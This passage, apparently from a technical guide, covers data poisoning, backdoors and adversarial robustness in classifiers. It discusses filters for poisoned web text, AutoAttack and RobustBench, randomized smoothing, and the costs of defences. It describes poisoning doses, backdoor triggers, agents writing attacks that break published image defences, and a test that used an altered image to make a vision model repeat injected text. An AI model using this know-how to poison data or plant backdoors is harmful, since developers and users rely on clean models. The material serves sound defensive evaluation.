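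The pass rate for ordinary text depended on the filters. Of the service's text, 0.1% passed the DCLM dataset's filters, 13.0% passed FineWeb's and 50.8% passed C4's. Real technical documentation passed at similar rates with DCLM (0.2%) and C4 (55.3%), but at a much lower rate with FineWeb (0.3%). The filters were apparently reacting to the format of technical writing, not to the false statements. DCLM's quality classifier, used alone, accepted 42.6% of the service's text but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

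Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this material, so they did not show that it causes harm. A defective code sample also differs from a backdoor example, which an attacker designs to cause a particular behaviour. They did run three published poisoning attacks through the filters, and the pass rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

Filters also remove a great deal of harmless text, which makes their effect on poison easy to overestimate. Graf and colleagues got their estimate for public comments from a method called HALFLIFE, which multiplies three shares:

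0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The first number is the share of pages with comment sections, out of 181,857 pages from the web archive Common Crawl. The second is the share of injected comments that survived conversion from web page to plain text. The third is the share of the remaining pages that passed three stages of filtering: simple rules (28.8% passed), a check for English (40.4%) and a quality classifier (47.1%).

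The result is a share of all pages, including those without comment sections. Among pages that have them, it would be about 4%. The paper's introduction gives the overall figure as 0.15%, but the three shares multiply to 0.13%. The researchers simulated the injection by replacing comments in saved copies of pages, so their estimate does not account for comments that a moderator or spam filter would have deleted.

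The filters removed 94.5% of the pages poisoned with injected text, but also 92.8% of pages with their original comments left in place. If one comment page in 1,000 were poisoned before filtering, about one in 1,300 would be poisoned afterwards.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the effect of unnatural poison, such as repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the injected false claims survived.

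### Rare but valid examples

A developer could respond by filtering more strictly, but that may also remove legitimate rare examples, which often look like outliers. Suppose a training set has 10,000 pictures of dogs, 20 of which show hairless breeds. Removing the most unusual 1% would discard 100 pictures, which could easily include all 20. If hairless dogs are equally rare in the test set, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy on dogs by only 0.2 percentage points, so the developer may never notice that the classifier doesn't work for people who own these breeds.

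Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that accuracy on rare cases can depend on memorising individual training examples. A classifier can learn what a typical dog looks like from any few hundred pictures of common breeds, but if only one picture shows a particular rare breed, no other training picture can replace it.

Verified examples can reduce the loss of clean pictures if they cover every class. With two verified pictures from each class, SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean pictures. When Han and colleagues chose the verified pictures at random, so that some classes could be missing, it removed about 1,500 to 2,200.

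Another approach is to keep the difficult examples and discard easy ones. A backdoor trigger is usually easy to learn, so a network soon becomes confident about pictures that contain it. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, measure uncertainty with

H = −Σ pₖ × ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k. Probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% give an H of 0.83, while 99.9% for one class gives about 0.01. They average a rescaled version of H over 40 rounds of training and keep the pictures with the highest averages. Between rounds, they also train the network to be less certain about pictures that are already uncertain, which separates them further from the poison.

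In most of the tests on CIFAR-10, 5% of the pictures were poisoned. The method kept 54% to 58% of the data, and at most 0.54% of what it kept was poisoned. Across eight backdoor attacks, the average success rate fell to 1.8%, with a worst case of 5.7%, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 94.4%. Rare pictures tend to be difficult, so this method should keep more of them than outlier removal does, but the experiments did not test rare pictures separately.

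Removing ambiguous pictures to reduce robust overfitting conflicts with the aim of removing poisoned ones. If the data contains a backdoor and a developer discards the pictures that are difficult for a network, the poisoned pictures are among those most likely to remain.

Defences can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. On unpoisoned Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training reached 62.2% accuracy. This fell to 37.5% with an older defence called ABL and to 61.2% with Zhao and Wressnegger's method.

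### Where the data came from

An integrity check, such as the fingerprint comparison that Carlini and colleagues recommended for web datasets, can detect a changed picture even if the new one looks normal and has a plausible label, but not whether the original was already poisoned. In the FLIP attack, every picture would match its fingerprint because the attacker changed only the labels.

Provenance records fill part of this gap by showing who supplied each picture or label. A developer who finds one planted label can recheck everything from the same annotator, including labels that look correct. Web addresses can serve a similar purpose. Poison Fountain generates new material for each request, so Zhang and colleagues could not search for known fingerprints. Instead, they looked up addresses people had disclosed on Reddit and found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in the 2026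 Common Crawl archives. They suggest that developers use these disclosures as a warning that does not depend on a page's content, although an attacker who wants to stay hidden has no reason to disclose an address.

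## How can developers measure data quality and exploitability together?

A developer can check labels, filter pictures and trace their origins without learning how easy the resulting classifier is to manipulate. To find that out, he has to attack it, and he has to repeat the test whenever the data changes:

1. He fixes the threat model, including the budget for altered inputs and the number of training examples an attacker might plant. He also sets aside a test set with carefully checked labels.
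2. He estimates the label-error rate of the training data, trains the classifier, and measures its clean accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE).
3. He attacks the test inputs and records robust accuracy at several budgets. He also measures ECE under attacks that change the confidence but not the label.
4. He adds rising numbers of poisoned examples to copies of the training set, trains a new classifier on each copy, and measures how often the attack works.
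5. He changes one thing about the data, such as a filter, and repeats steps 2 to 4.

The test set has to stay the same throughout. If a new filter removes blurred pictures from both the training set and the test set, accuracy may rise only because the test has become easier. Training also involves chance, so developers need to train each version several times before they can trust a difference of a point or two.

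### Why a fixed attack overstates robustness

PGD is a stricter test than FGSM, but it can still overstate robustness. Most developers used to run it with a fixed step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons why PGD fails.

In tests of PGD with several fixed step sizes, the loss tended to level off too low at every size. Auto-PGD (APGD), a modified version, starts with a step of twice the budget ε. At set points, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped rising. It then continues from the best image found so far.

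The cross-entropy loss has the weakness that defensive distillation exposed: very large logits can make its gradient round to zero. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which stays the same if someone multiplies all the logits by the same number:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −(2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change it.

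AutoAttack combines four attacks:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps towards any error.
2. APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, a gradient method, looks for the smallest change that produces an error, again trying nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The tester has no settings to tune, so cannot weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

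Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers that had no random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for 8. A CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under one attack and 0% under another.

### RobustBench and a score that collapsed

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10, it uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5. It excludes classifiers that generally have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these designs can stop standard attacks without making the classifier more robust. A developer whose system rounds its inputs or adds random noise therefore needs more than the standard test.

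Even a classifier that meets these rules can score too high. A CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, but better tests lowered that figure in stages.

| Attack on the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.3% |
| Tests in the original paper | 52.4% |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 40.0% |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | 32.3% |
| FAB | 79.3% |
| Square Attack, one run | 20.4% |
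| All four together (AutoAttack) | 18.5% |
| Square Attack, 30 restarts | 7.4% |

FAB fooled the network on no additional images, while Square Attack, which doesn't use the network's gradients, did best. An attacker with the gradients should do at least as well as one without them, so this result suggests gradient masking. Croce and colleagues noticed this and gave Square Attack more random starts, which lowered accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reach.

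On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, RobustBench's networks trained against L-infinity attacks had an average expected calibration error of 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. Most were underconfident, like the adversarially trained networks that Emde and colleagues tested, and temperature scaling removed much of the difference. Robust accuracy also varied widely between classes and was especially low for deer. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that the leaderboard has no ordinary models for comparison, so developers should test their own undefended classifier alongside the defended one.

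### Adaptive attacks

The extra restarts were a simple adaptive attack, an attack designed for one particular defence. Other defences take more work to attack. For example, if a defence blurs each picture before classifying it, the attacker computes the gradient through the blur.

Attempting an adaptive attack does not guarantee a sound test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

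Language-model agents now cast some doubt on that conclusion, because they can write a new attack for each defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of published image defences and asked for adversarial examples. Their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in researchers' original code. On the original code, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%, and later models may well do better.

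Many of the agents' failures came from software problems. In a preprint of the same work, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tracked their best agent on 51 implementations of real defences, counting a defence as broken if its robust accuracy fell below half its clean accuracy. The agent got 31 running in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, made FGSM work on 13 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. An agent's failure is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, but a success shows that the defence is broken, because anyone can check the altered images.

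Other work automates the choice among existing attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image, which gives robust accuracy at every budget at once. If the smallest changes found for five images are 1, 3, 4, 9 and 12 out of 255, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 2 and 40% at a budget of 8. Their program builds a set of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever one improves the result most per query. Under an L2 budget, a set limited to 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences, though AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

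Their results also support Biggio and Roli's advice to test at more than one budget. When they moved away from RobustBench's L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a tool that screens for gradient masking before it runs computationally intensive attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the tool flagged did have masking. This figure comes from the tool's sole author and does not measure how many masked models the screen missed.

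### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is the method behind the certified calibration results described earlier. It can prove that no change up to a certain L2 size will alter a classifier's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an input as follows:

1. They make 100 copies of the input, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and classify the copies with an ordinary network. The most common answer becomes the candidate class.
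2. They classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get the candidate class.
3. From this count they calculate p_A, a lower limit on the true probability of the candidate class under noise. The limit holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p_A is above 50%, they return the class and a radius R. Otherwise the classifier abstains.

The general formula for the radius is

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

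where p_B is an upper limit on the probability of any other class, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A, as the procedure does, simplifies the formula to

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Suppose σ is 0.5 and about 90,300 of the 100,000 noisy copies of a picture get the label "cat". The lower limit p_A is then 90%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No change with an L2 size below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. A change of 0.64 could shift a single value by 64% of the brightness range or, if spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, shift each value by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale.

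The proof works by considering the worst network that would still give these counts. If the attacker makes a change of size ‖δ‖, that network labels the noisy copies "cat" with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖ / σ)

A change of 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, at which point "cat" stops being the most common answer. The proof doesn't depend on the network's design, so it applies to networks of any size.

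More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using one with 44% clean accuracy. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, by Ghiasi and colleagues, which alters a picture by more than the certified radius in ways people still cannot see. The altered picture then gets its own certificate for the wrong class. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain by altering a picture so that, when noise is added, the classifier chooses two classes almost equally often.

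### "No attack found" and "no attack exists"

An attack that fails on an image shows only that this attack, with these settings, found nothing. A certificate rules out every attack within its radius. The two results therefore bound the true robust accuracy from opposite sides:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

All three figures must refer to the same classifier, norm and budget. Croce and Hein report a case where the bounds are close. An MNIST network trained for certification had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its measured accuracy to 93.96%, so better attacks could lower that score by at most 0.64 points. The gap is usually much wider. If attacks fail on 60% of images but certificates cover only 35%, it is unknown whether a stronger attack would succeed on the other 25%.

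Statistics can put a limit on how often a known attack works. If an attack has a success rate p, the probability that it fails in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

After 0 successes in 300 trials, an attack's success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a million attempts on a service might produce 10,000 wrong answers. That 1% bound applies only to the attack tested, on inputs like those in the test. For example, zero successes for FAB on Xiao and colleagues' network would not have indicated how often Square Attack would succeed.

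The trials must also be independent. If a developer trains one classifier on poisoned data and tries the trigger on 1,000 pictures without success, he has good evidence about that classifier but only one trial of whether training on the data creates a backdoor. If he trains 20 classifiers and none develops a backdoor, the upper bound on the probability that the next one will is still about 14%.

### Poison-dose curves

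A poison-dose curve plots attack success against the number of poisoned examples in the training set. For a backdoor, the developer might train several classifiers at each dose of 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 poisoned examples, and record the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that each classifier assigns to the attacker's target class, along with its accuracy on clean inputs. The zero dose is necessary because a classifier trained without poisoned examples also makes some of these errors.

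Developers should insert the poisoned examples before their usual quality checks and count how many pass. This tests both the filters and the training method, but developers need to estimate separately how likely an outside attacker is to get an example into the raw data. They should keep the poisoned classifiers in an isolated environment and never deploy them.

Each curve describes one attack, so a single curve can make a training set look far safer than it is, as Hu and colleagues' results with different triggers show. If the model is large, the developer may have to test smaller models instead, which can also understate the risk.

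A report should give each dose of poisoned data both as a count and as a percentage. One hundred poisoned pictures make up 1% of a set of 10,000 but 0.001% of a set of 10 million. The count matters more when an attacker has to create and submit each example. If the attacker instead controls a fixed share of the sources, such as the expired domains behind a web dataset, the percentage matters more because the count grows with the dataset.

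### Two training sets compared

The figures in this table are invented. They describe two image classifiers with the same design and training method, one trained on a small curated set and the other on a large scraped set. Both are tested on the same images.

| Measure (invented figures) | Curated, 50,000 images | Scraped, 5,000,000 images | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.5% | 6% | Curated |
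| Clean accuracy | 88% | 94% | Scraped |
| ECE, no attack | 0.05 | 0.04 | Scraped |
| Robust accuracy, budget 4/255 | 70% | 73% | Scraped |
| Robust accuracy, budget 8/255 | 51% | 46% | Curated |
| ECE under a label-preserving attack | 0.34 | 0.22 | Scraped |
| Poisoned images for 50% backdoor success | 60 | 150 | Scraped |
| The same dose as a share of the set | 0.12% | 0.003% | Curated |

The curated set has far fewer wrong labels, but the classifier trained on it is less accurate on ordinary pictures. That classifier is also easier to fool with small changes and harder to fool with large ones, so the developer needs to know how large a change an attacker could realistically make.

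The two poisoning rows differ on which set is easier to poison. An attacker who submits images one at a time needs 150 for the scraped set but only 60 for the curated one. An attacker who controls 0.01% of a set's images has 500 in the scraped set, more than three times what he needs, but only 5 in the curated set. The curated set might also have stricter checks on contributors, which would make even 60 images hard to place.

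If such a table is reduced to one score, the ranking of the datasets can depend on how clean and robust accuracy are weighted. A simple average of clean accuracy and robust accuracy at the larger budget puts the scraped set ahead of the curated one, 70.0 to 69.5. If robust accuracy counts for 60% of the score, the curated set leads by 65.8 to 65.2.

Scionis and colleagues propose a score that does not depend on a single budget. It compares a classifier's robust accuracy at each budget with the best result any tested defence achieved there. This is fairer than ranking classifiers at one arbitrary budget, but a classifier that resists small changes well can get the same score as one that resists large changes well. The score also leaves out calibration and poisoning.

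A combined score can also hide a serious weakness. A classifier with excellent accuracy might get a high average even if ten poisoned pictures were enough to plant a backdoor. The right weights depend on who is likely to attack and how much harm each kind of error does. These differ between an app that sorts holiday photographs and a filter that people try to get past every day. Developers who publish a combined score should therefore also publish its parts and weights.

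## What does protection cost, and how can developers choose?

Adversarial training, the main defence against altered inputs, makes training slower and usually makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is the change to the input and E is the average over the training data. The inner part is the attacker's problem, which is to find the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer part is the developer's, which is to choose weights that keep even that loss low. In practice the developer alternates between the two:

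1. He takes a batch of training images and attacks each one with PGD, using the network's current weights.
2. He updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels.
3. He takes the next batch and attacks it afresh, because the network has changed.

Each PGD step needs about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Training against 7-step PGD therefore takes about eight times as long as ordinary training, so a 10-hour run becomes an 80-hour one. Training against FGSM, which uses a single step, would only double the time, but a network can learn to resist that step through gradient masking and remain vulnerable to PGD. Vassilev and colleagues warn that adversarial training may require too much computation to be practical for models with several kinds of input. A model that takes images, sound and text has seven combinations of inputs that an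 attacker might alter.

Developers can also use more computing power while a model is in use, by letting it reason for longer. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, studied this for models that answer questions about images. They cite an earlier test in which attacks on OpenAI's o1-v succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested. In their own experiment, they told each model to ignore any text in a picture, then used PGD to alter the picture to make the model repeat that text. The instruction made the attack much harder on a model with extensive adversarial training, raising the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. On a moderately robust model the loss rose only from 7.0 to 7.2, and on an undefended model the attack succeeded despite the instruction. Longer reasoning therefore seems to supplement adversarial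 training rather than replace it.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

The ear-and-fur classifier shows how clean accuracy and robustness can conflict. It computes 2 × ear + w × fur, and w = 80 gives the highest clean accuracy. If an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.2, which is enough to reverse a typical fur reading, raising w toward 80 improves accuracy on natural animals but lowers it on attacked ones.

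| Weight on fur, w | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| 10 | 92.7% | 61.5% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 42.9% |
| 80 | 98.7% | 7.6% |

Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 would set w to zero, since any use of fur raises the worst-case loss.

In 2019 Tsipras and colleagues proved that no training method can escape this conflict for some kinds of data. In their example, one feature agrees with the label with probability p and resists the attack, while many others agree only weakly and the attacker can reverse them. If a classifier has an error rate of e on clean inputs, then

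robust accuracy ≤ e × p / (1 − p)

If the strong feature matches the label with probability p = 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. The proof applies to data designed to have this trade-off. In the example from Schmidt and colleagues where every value is +1 or −1, rounding undoes small changes without reducing accuracy. How closely real images resemble either case has to be measured.

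TRADES, a training method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published the same year, lets the developer choose a point between the extremes. It starts from the fact that robust error has two parts. Some inputs are already wrong without an attack, and others are right but close enough to a decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. TRADES gives each part its own term:

L(x, y) + β × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

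The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(a ‖ b) = Σ aₖ × ln(aₖ / bₖ), measures how far the probabilities move when the attacker changes the input. Suppose a network gives a cat photograph 88% for "cat" and 12% for "dog", and the worst permitted change turns these into 60% and 40%. The first term of the loss is 0.13 and the divergence is 0.19. With β = 1 the total loss is 0.32, and with β = 6 it is 1.28, about nine-tenths of which comes from the divergence. A higher β makes the network's answers more stable but usually lowers its accuracy on clean inputs.

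*VanillaBench* also cites Pang and colleagues (2022), who argue that the usual definition of robustness creates part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy. That definition requires a network to give the same answer for every altered input within the budget, even where the true probabilities of the classes change. They propose comparing the network's probabilities at each altered input with the true probabilities there, so that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly robust. Since nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, training has to approximate them.

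Their definition works for images that the attack has made ambiguous, but it is less useful when the true class is still clear. The ear-and-fur classifier with w = 80 computes exact probabilities, so it would count as perfectly robust even though it classifies only 7.6% of attacked animals correctly.

Mixed models combine an accurate network with a robust one. Suppose a mixture gives the robust network 60% of the weight. An attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the accurate network gives "dog" 99%, while the robust one gives "cat" 70%. The mixture gives "cat" only 42% and misclassifies the picture. If the developer first sharpens the robust network's probabilities, so that 70% becomes 95%, the mixture gives "cat" 57% and classifies it correctly. This works only if the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. MixedNUTS, a mixed model by Bai and colleagues,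 had the highest clean accuracy of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* compares under the L-infinity budget. Its accuracy of about 95.2% was still 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary model, and every prediction requires running two networks.

### The measured gap

Researchers who publish a robust model usually report its clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy the same network would have achieved with ordinary training. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, provides that comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. Its robust accuracies come from AutoAttack.

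| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to a matched ordinary network | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

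About half of the matches are proxies. They cover 94 models and use a related design because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the same one. This matters most for CIFAR-100, where only 10 of the 38 matches are exact and leaving out the others shrinks the gap by 3.5 points. All the ImageNet matches are exact. Some of the robust models also had extra training data, including about a quarter of those for CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity budget. Their gaps may therefore understate how much adversarial training lowers accuracy when the data stays the same.

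The averages include many old models, and the best ones do much better. The most robust CIFAR-10 network under the L-infinity budget has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, which are 6 and 22 points above the averages for robust models. A developer who starts from an average model can therefore improve both at once, and has to trade one for the other only near the best results achieved so far. The most robust CIFAR-10 network is still 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary one. On ImageNet, the most robust model has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary model.

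### When is the loss worth it?

A defended classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs and fewer on attacked ones, so the choice depends on how many inputs are attacked. Let q be that share, c the loss of clean accuracy, and r the defended model's robust accuracy. If the undefended model fails on every attacked input and all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

c × (1 − q) = r × q, or q = c / (c + r)

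For the average CIFAR-10 model in the L-infinity group, c is 7.59 points and r is 53.44%, which gives

q = 7.59 / (7.59 + 53.44) = 12.4%

The defended model is better if attackers alter more than about one input in eight. The break-even share is 4.4% for the L2 group, 15.4% for ImageNet and 35.2% for CIFAR-100. Few services are likely to face attacks on that many of their inputs, so by this measure most would do better without the defence.

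The terms are often wrong, however, because errors are rarely equally harmful. If an error on an attacked input does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes c / (c + k × r).

| Cost of an error under attack, relative to an ordinary error | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 58.7% |
| Equal | 12.4% |
| 10 times | 1.4% |
| 100 times | 0.14% |

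An app that sorts holiday photographs might belong in the top row, because a user who fools it mostly harms himself. For a system that approves payments, a successful fraud could easily cost a hundred times as much as delaying an honest customer, and the defence would then be worthwhile if fraudsters altered one payment in 700.

Assuming that the undefended model always fails favours the defence. If attackers only crop or blur their pictures, the undefended model might get 60% of them right and the defended one 80%. The benefit per attacked input is then 20 percentage points instead of 53, and the break-even share at equal costs rises to 27.5%.

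The calculation also assumes that each attacked input counts once. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter may need only one success and have many pictures to choose from. If a filter withstands the attack on 53.44% of pictures, and its failures are independent, the chance that it withstands attacks with ten such pictures is about 0.2%. Adversarial training would then do little for the developer without a limit on the number of attempts. q is also not fixed, because attackers may go elsewhere once a classifier becomes harder to fool, or more may come once they hear that it is easy to fool.

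### Splitting the training data

Adversarial training as described here protects against altered inputs, not planted training examples. For poisoned data, a developer can train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote:

1. He assigns each example to one of k parts, using a rule that depends only on the example itself, such as a digital fingerprint of the picture.
2. He trains one model on each part, with the random seeds fixed in advance.
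3. Each model votes on a new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

An added example can affect only the part it lands in, so it can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up shrinks the lead by two, so if the winner leads by g votes, the answer cannot change unless the attacker plants at least g/2 examples. Suppose 250 models give "cat" 150 votes, "dog" 60 and "fox" 40, so "cat" leads by 90. With 44 planted examples, "cat" would still win by at least 106 to 104, and with 45 there could be a tie. This guarantee, called a certificate, holds whatever the planted examples contain, including triggers nobody has thought of. Replacing an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may land in a different part.

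The method loses accuracy because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. The last column below gives the best possible case, in which every model votes for the same class.

| Parts made from 50,000 pictures | Pictures per model | Most planted examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 4 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 24 |
| 250 | 200 | 124 |

Models trained on 200 pictures each will often disagree, so the real guarantee is much smaller on many inputs, and some inputs get none. The problem is worst for rare cases. If only 20 of the 50,000 pictures show hairless dogs, at least 230 of the 250 models were trained without any, and they can outvote the rest.

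A larger training set eases the conflict. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 planted examples were enough for an attack to succeed. Tolerating that many requires splitting the training set into at least 501 parts and training one model on each. Each model then gets about 100 pictures from a set of 50,000, or about 100,000 from a set of 50 million. This advantage disappears if the attacker controls a fixed share of the sources. If each model passes through its own part the usual number of times, training them all takes about as much computation as training one model on the whole set, but every prediction requires running all the models. Vassilev and colleagues find certified defences of this general type encouraging but say that applying them to very large models remains a challenge.

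### What does removing a backdoor cost?

Instead of preventing a backdoor, a developer can try to remove it from the finished network, for example by training the network further on clean data. Benchmarks report the cost of this as the drop in the poisoned network's clean accuracy. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, a paper from October 2026, argue that the figure is misleading because the same treatment might lower the accuracy of any network. They propose a control: apply the defence to a never-poisoned twin, trained with the same recipe, schedule and random seed. They call the twin's loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a shopkeeper subtracts:

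tare = twin's accuracy before the defence − twin's accuracy after it

They tested eight defences on CIFAR-10 networks that had learned the BadNets backdoor. Four of them show how far the two figures can diverge. (Most twins had seen up to ten poisoned images, since the benchmark's software doesn't accept zero, and the researchers rejected any twin in which the backdoor worked 5% of the time.)

| Defence | Accuracy lost by the poisoned network | Accuracy lost by the twin |
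|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 points | 0.13 points |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 points (a gain) | 1.05 points |
| SAU | 1.39 points | 2.70 points |
| I-BAU | 3.85 points | 5.70 points |

The benchmark figure makes fine-pruning look free, yet it costs a healthy network about a point. Most developers don't know whether their network has a backdoor, so they need both columns. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected cost is

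(1 − p) × tare + p × loss on the poisoned network

When the probability that a network is poisoned is 1%, fine-tuning loses 0.14 points and fine-pruning loses 1.04, whereas fine-pruning loses less on a network that is certainly poisoned. Xu and colleagues found four such reversals among pairs of defences on BadNets, but none held up on two other attacks. These results justify checking for a reversal but don't establish a new ranking of defences.

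The control also exposed a fault in the benchmark, BackdoorBench. For three of its sixteen attacks, the settings never lower the learning rate, so the poisoned networks are still undertrained when the defence is applied. Fine-tuning finishes their training, and the benchmark counts the resulting gain in accuracy as an effect of the defence. For one of these attacks, WaNet, three defences raised the accuracy of never-poisoned twins by an average of 1.84 points. When the researchers changed only the learning-rate schedule, the same defences lowered accuracy by 0.78 points. Two of the 48 defence papers they read had relied on these cases to claim that their defences did not reduce accuracy.

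A defence with few drawbacks may still fail. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related method removed the BadNets backdoor in every run, but they removed the backdoor in only 1 of 69 tests on four other attacks. The study's main results come from small networks and the CIFAR datasets, so the drawbacks may differ for other models. The control is easy to apply elsewhere, because a developer who does not know which examples are poisoned can use a separately trained clean model as the twin. This substitute gave similar results for fine-tuning and fine-pruning.

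### A small trusted set, a large scraped set, or both

The amount of clean data also affects how much accuracy is lost. On networks without a backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when Xu and colleagues used 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when they used all of it. A trusted set can therefore be too small to repair a network without reducing its accuracy.

Checking data by hand is slow. If two people each spend 30 seconds on a picture, 5,000 pictures take 83 hours, and 5 million take 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person. Using only trusted data gives attackers fewer places to hide a malicious example, but it also leaves the developer with fewer rare cases and less data for adversarial training. A scraped set provides more of both, but its owner cannot inspect it fully. Vassilev and colleagues note that no single organisation usually controls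 all the data behind a large general-purpose model.

Using both sets in different roles is often the better choice. The scraped set can teach a network general features, and the trusted set can do the jobs in which a planted example would do the most harm:

- testing the classifier, with pictures that it never trains on
- calibrating its confidence and setting thresholds
- giving poison detectors verified examples for comparison
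- teaching the final classes, if there are enough pictures

Developers should divide the trusted set between fine-tuning and testing before they start. Testing a classifier on the same pictures used to fine-tune it will overstate its performance.

Ignoring the scraped labels and learning the classes only from trusted ones stops attacks that only change labels, such as FLIP, but not attacks that work through the pictures. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on methods that learn from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data, in which poisoning a small fraction of the unlabelled data changes the model's answer on a chosen input. The developer still needs to check the scraped set's integrity, filter it, and use dose curves to see what gets through.

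### Standards and legal duties

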